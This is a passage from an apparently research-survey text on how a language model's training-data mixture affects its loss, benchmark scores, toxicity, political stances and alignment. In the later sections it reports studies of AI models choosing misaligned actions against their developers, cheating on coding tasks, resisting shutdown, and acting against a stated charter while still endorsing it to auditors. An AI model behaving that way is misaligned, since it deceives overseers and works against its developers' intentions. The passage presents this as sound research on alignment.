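The loss on articles can fall while the model writes fewer of them. Suppose that, in the earlier encyclopedia example, academic papers have t = −0.5 and web pages have t = 0. A developer raises the papers' share from 10% to 40% and cuts the articles' share from 2% to 1%, with web pages making up the rest. The law predicts that the loss on articles falls from 3.39 to 3.21, because what the model learns from papers also helps it predict articles. By the mixture argument, the model would still start articles less often.

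The mixing laws also use token shares, so they would predict the same loss if developers split every book into short pieces, even though the model would then begin documents with book text far more often. The same mismatch between loss and how often a model writes a kind of text undermined Liang and colleagues' attempt to infer a source's share from its loss.

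## Predicting abilities and behaviour from the training mixture

Developers care about loss mainly because they want models that answer questions correctly, write working code and behave well. Mixing laws don't predict any of this directly. To see how much these abilities and behaviours depend on the mixture, researchers have compared the test scores of existing models and trained new models on corpora that differ in one kind of text.

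### Benchmark scores of 92 base models

Liu and colleagues sampled unprompted text from base models to predict their benchmark scores. They described 92 models, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, by a long list of features. Some features came from published documentation, such as the number of training tokens, details of the network design, and the share of training data from each of five broad sources. Others came from the samples, such as the proportion that looked like web pages.

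For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained a regression model built from decision trees to predict a language model's score. They fitted it to two-thirds of the language models, predicted the scores of the rest, and rotated the groups until every language model had a prediction. One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens. For the other, they kept adding whichever feature reduced the error most, until no feature made a noticeable difference.

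The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the benchmarks. In Lambada, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HumanEval, it writes short Python functions.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Size and token count only | All useful features | Reduction from the extra features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
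| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU (five examples in the prompt) | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. Model size and token count remove about two-thirds of the error on exam questions. They predict code scores much less accurately, which makes sense because a large model that has seen little code will still write it badly. Even with every useful feature, the typical error on HumanEval is about 7 points, too large to rank models with similar scores.

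The improvement is probably slightly overstated. The researchers kept a feature only if it lowered the prediction error, so the larger predictor was very unlikely to do worse than the smaller one. Many of the 92 models belong to families that share a corpus. If the groups split families at random, the predictor could do well on one Pythia model because it resembles the others. The extra features also include the network's design, though Liu and colleagues found that this mattered much less than the data.

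### Code, web text and the confirmatory runs

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features that contributed to it, to see which features mattered. Models with more than about 20 to 25% code in their training data had higher predicted scores on HumanEval but lower ones on Lambada, HellaSwag and other language tests. A share of 15 to 25% seemed to balance coding and language performance. Models whose samples looked more like web pages did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

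The researchers then tested both findings by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures of Dolma. Each run used 10 billion tokens, the first tenth of a learning-rate schedule designed for 100 billion. They measured losses on the benchmark questions because differences in accuracy between such small models could easily be noise.

The code results agreed with the predictions. About 8% code was best for language tests alone, and 15 to 25% was a reasonable compromise between language and coding. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell as predicted when the share of web pages rose, but the loss was slightly lower with 50% web pages than with 30%.

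The evidence on truthfulness was weak from the start. The 92 models hardly differ on TruthfulQA, since guessing the median score gives an error of only 3.72 points, and the web finding relied on shares estimated from samples. The code finding has stronger support, since it appears on several benchmarks and held up in the controlled runs.

### Why the comparison shows association

A comparison of existing models can't separate the effect of the mixture from the effects of their developers' other choices. Suppose general-purpose models have 10% code and score 70 on a reading test, while models from companies that build coding tools have 40% code and score 60. Code may have lowered the score, but those companies may also have picked drier prose or put less effort into cleaning their web pages. If the regression had no feature for these choices, it would assign the whole gap to code. Release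 date causes a similar problem, because common choices of data and network design change together over time.

The controlled runs keep the network and the training length fixed, so adding code means removing other text. Their results show the effect of replacing Dolma's other text with code, and replacing a different kind of text might have had a different effect.

Decision trees also can't extrapolate trends beyond the data they were fitted to. A tree sorts models by questions such as "more than 20% code?" and gives every model in the same branch the same prediction, so raising a value past the largest in that data doesn't change the prediction. Liu and colleagues' data covers models trained on roughly 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens. Their predictor would therefore treat Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage alone, much like a model trained on 3 trillion.

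Newer models also differ in ways that five broad sources don't capture. ByteDance's two base models differ by 20 points on MATH because one was trained on synthetic instruction data, which fits none of the five. Measuring how often a model writes about a subject can't replace this detail about training data, since Kwon and Zou found that frequency doesn't reliably indicate competence.

### Does behaviour follow the proportions in the data?

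Behaviour is harder to score than arithmetic, and researchers disagree about how well the data predicts it. Some think a model largely mirrors its corpus, so a developer can roughly predict its behaviour by counting the toxic pages or political opinions in the data. Others think models generalise from their training text in ways that counting doesn't reveal, so a small or harmless-looking addition can change behaviour in other contexts.

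On the surface, a study of political opinions is good evidence for the first position. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training corpora don't overlap. They asked each model about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, with 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance. They also used a language model to classify documents from the corpora as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration.

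For each policy, the corpus has a stance score of

$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents. Across the eight policies, these scores had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' own stances. The correlation was already 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model, so post-training didn't create it. Pythia was the exception. Its correlation of 0.66 wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

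But the four pretraining datasets' political leanings correlate even more strongly with one another, at 0.96 on average, than with the models' stances. Falcon's stances would therefore probably match Olmo 3's data nearly as well as Falcon's own. The study shows that models share the political leanings common to English web text, but, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show that a model's stances would change if its developers changed the political balance of its training data.

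### Toxic text in pretraining

Controlled experiments avoid this problem by deliberately changing the data. In an early set of experiments, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and the Pile. In some versions, they removed documents that an automatic classifier rated as toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit. Models trained on the filtered versions wrote less toxic text, as the mirror position predicts, but did worse on other tasks.

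When a quality filter removed text unlike Wikipedia and books, the models trained on the rest scored higher on most tests but also wrote more toxic text. In these corpora, documents with high toxicity scores tended to be of higher quality by the filter's measure, so a developer who assumed that low-quality pages were the toxic ones would have expected the filter to reduce toxic output. Books were both the most readable and the most toxic source in the Pile. Longpre and colleagues concluded that the characteristics of the text weren't enough to predict a filter's effects.

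Toxic training data can also make a finished assistant less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two runs at each level. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including direct preference optimisation (DPO, a common form of preference alignment) and steering the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity.

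The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of two sets of test prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
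| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the base model trained with 4chan text is more toxic than the clean model, as its mixture would suggest, but after every treatment it is less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues argue that a model that sees more toxic text forms a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can target. In support of this, linear probes detected toxicity slightly more accurately in the 4chan model's activations than in the clean model's.

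The steering result overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also did more damage to that model, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. With medium steering, the 4chan model's loss was 2.85, close to that of the strongly steered clean model. At these settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the two models' losses differed by only 0.02.

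The best share of 4chan text was around 10 to 15%, depending on the treatment. The models were small and trained on just over 20 billion tokens, so this range probably won't carry over to large models.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found that removing harmful text can backfire. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text throughout. The others were also trained on harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger and on examples of refusing harmful requests, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt, and the models that started at 20% or 60% were the least likely. The safe-only model's training data also lacked the refusal examples, so its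 result isn't purely an effect of missing harmful text.

Filtering may work better for removing knowledge than for removing a manner of speaking. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that a model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions by recognising that the material is unfamiliar. Toxicity is harder to recognise without examples, because toxic sentences consist largely of ordinary words.

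### Text about how AI systems behave

Web pages also describe AI systems, often in stories where the systems deceive people or resist being switched off. A model that learns to write as an AI assistant might learn from these pages how such a character acts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in a late stage.

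The researchers trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they removed documents with AI-related terms, about 9% of the pretraining corpus, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the remaining two on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. These documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes choices and behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

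To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, such as making a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios based on articles, with about 2,800 of each kind per scenario, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against its developers' intentions.

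| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples have a large effect, which extends to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The mirror position can explain how documents that make up only 1% of the corpus have such a large effect. Most of the corpus is irrelevant to a prompt about an AI facing a dilemma. The relevant documents are those about AI systems in similar situations, and the synthetic documents probably make up most of them.

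By the same reasoning, an equal amount of bad examples should have raised the rate towards 90%, but it rose only from the ordinary model's 45% to 51% on the article scenarios, and not at all on the others. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options, so they are weak evidence that stories about dangerous AI make models dangerous. The fall to 31% after filtering is better evidence, although the filter also removed a lot of other text about AI.

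### How much survives post-training

All four models then received the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Much of the benefit of the good examples survived. When the models were instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan text.

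Adding good examples only in the last billion tokens of pretraining worked almost as well as including them throughout, though it used about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, and without a system prompt, the model that saw them late had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw them throughout. Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points, though some of that drop may be chance because each version was trained only once.

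These results come from multiple-choice questions and fairly light post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a harder test. Researchers trained copies of a model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents. They then gave these copies and an untreated copy the same reasoning training, but no safety training.

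On the original scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found. On tests using chat conversations, the model trained with good documents and the one trained with bad documents mostly did equally well, and both matched or beat the untreated model. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the models' averages didn't differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on text about misbehaviour of either kind may help a model learn good conduct later, but treats this as a guess.

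In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how little later data it takes to undo such an effect. They invented a world in which an AI chooses ships for trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples where following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

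When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked about its values would have missed the change.

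Rules without examples also transferred poorly. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, charter training raised compliance from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues also removed the examples of those two clauses from the earlier documents, leaving only descriptions. The share of a corpus devoted to a principle is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will act on it.

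### Predicting side effects by reading the data

The strongest evidence that behaviour is hard to foresee comes from fine-tuning. Training a chat model to write insecure code can make it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training a model on outdated bird names can make it answer as though it were the nineteenth century. Neither dataset contains the behaviour it causes, so counting examples of that behaviour in the data would not predict it.

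*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) described a way to find such datasets automatically. A search program generated candidate sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each, and looked for an increase in one of eight behaviours. It favoured sets that resembled ordinary training data and whose effects other language models failed to predict. The search found 6,575 sets. One contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

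The researchers then asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and predict which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, and a prediction counted as correct if it named any of them.

| | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the search had targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
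| Best language model | 86% | 57% |

The human readers made 168 predictions, enough to show that they did slightly better than chance. Their accuracy fell from 24 points above chance to 5 points above as the datasets became harder for language models to predict. The best model's score of 86% is partly luck, because when it missed the targeted behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist being shut down, which was true of two-thirds of the datasets. The stricter score of 57% is a better measure of its skill and is still far above the human score.

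The search selected datasets for being hard to predict, so these figures don't show how predictable ordinary data is. The effects were often modest, and some failed to appear when the researchers repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, so the effects aren't limited to one small model. Surprising effects can also happen without anyone searching for them. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which data meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered only after release.

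The study is about fine-tuning, so its findings may not apply to pretraining. A model learns from its fine-tuning set last, with nothing else mixed in. The same 150 examples among billions of web pages would probably have no measurable effect. However, a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read in full, while 150 examples take about an hour to read.

### Whether the surprises follow rules

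Behaviour that is hard to predict today can still follow regularly from the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and that researchers should study it by using the base model to measure how similar the training examples are, instead of inventing personalities for the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) provides some support. In most of its experiments, including one with a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, broad misalignment rose steadily as the loss on the training data fell.

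Another explanation is the persona selection model, a 2026 proposal summarised in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). It holds that a base model learns many personas from pretraining text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Insecure code would then be evidence about who is writing, much as the opening "Exercise 1." is evidence about the kind of document. If careless or malicious people write most such code, training on it would raise the probability of a persona that also gives bad advice.

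Research on internal activations fits this account. Lu and colleagues looked for the main directions along which a chat model's activations vary as it plays different characters. For Gemma 2 27B, the directions were nearly identical in the base model, which suggests that they come from pretraining. However, the base model was processing text that the chat model had written, so the test shows that the two models represent these characters similarly, but not how often the base model would write them.

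Tice and colleagues added documents about well-behaved AI to the training data and found no protection against emergent misalignment. If the persona account is right, the documents should have protected the model by strengthening a good character. Developers can use the regular relationship with loss to predict roughly how much an unwanted behaviour will grow during training, but only after they know which behaviour to test for.
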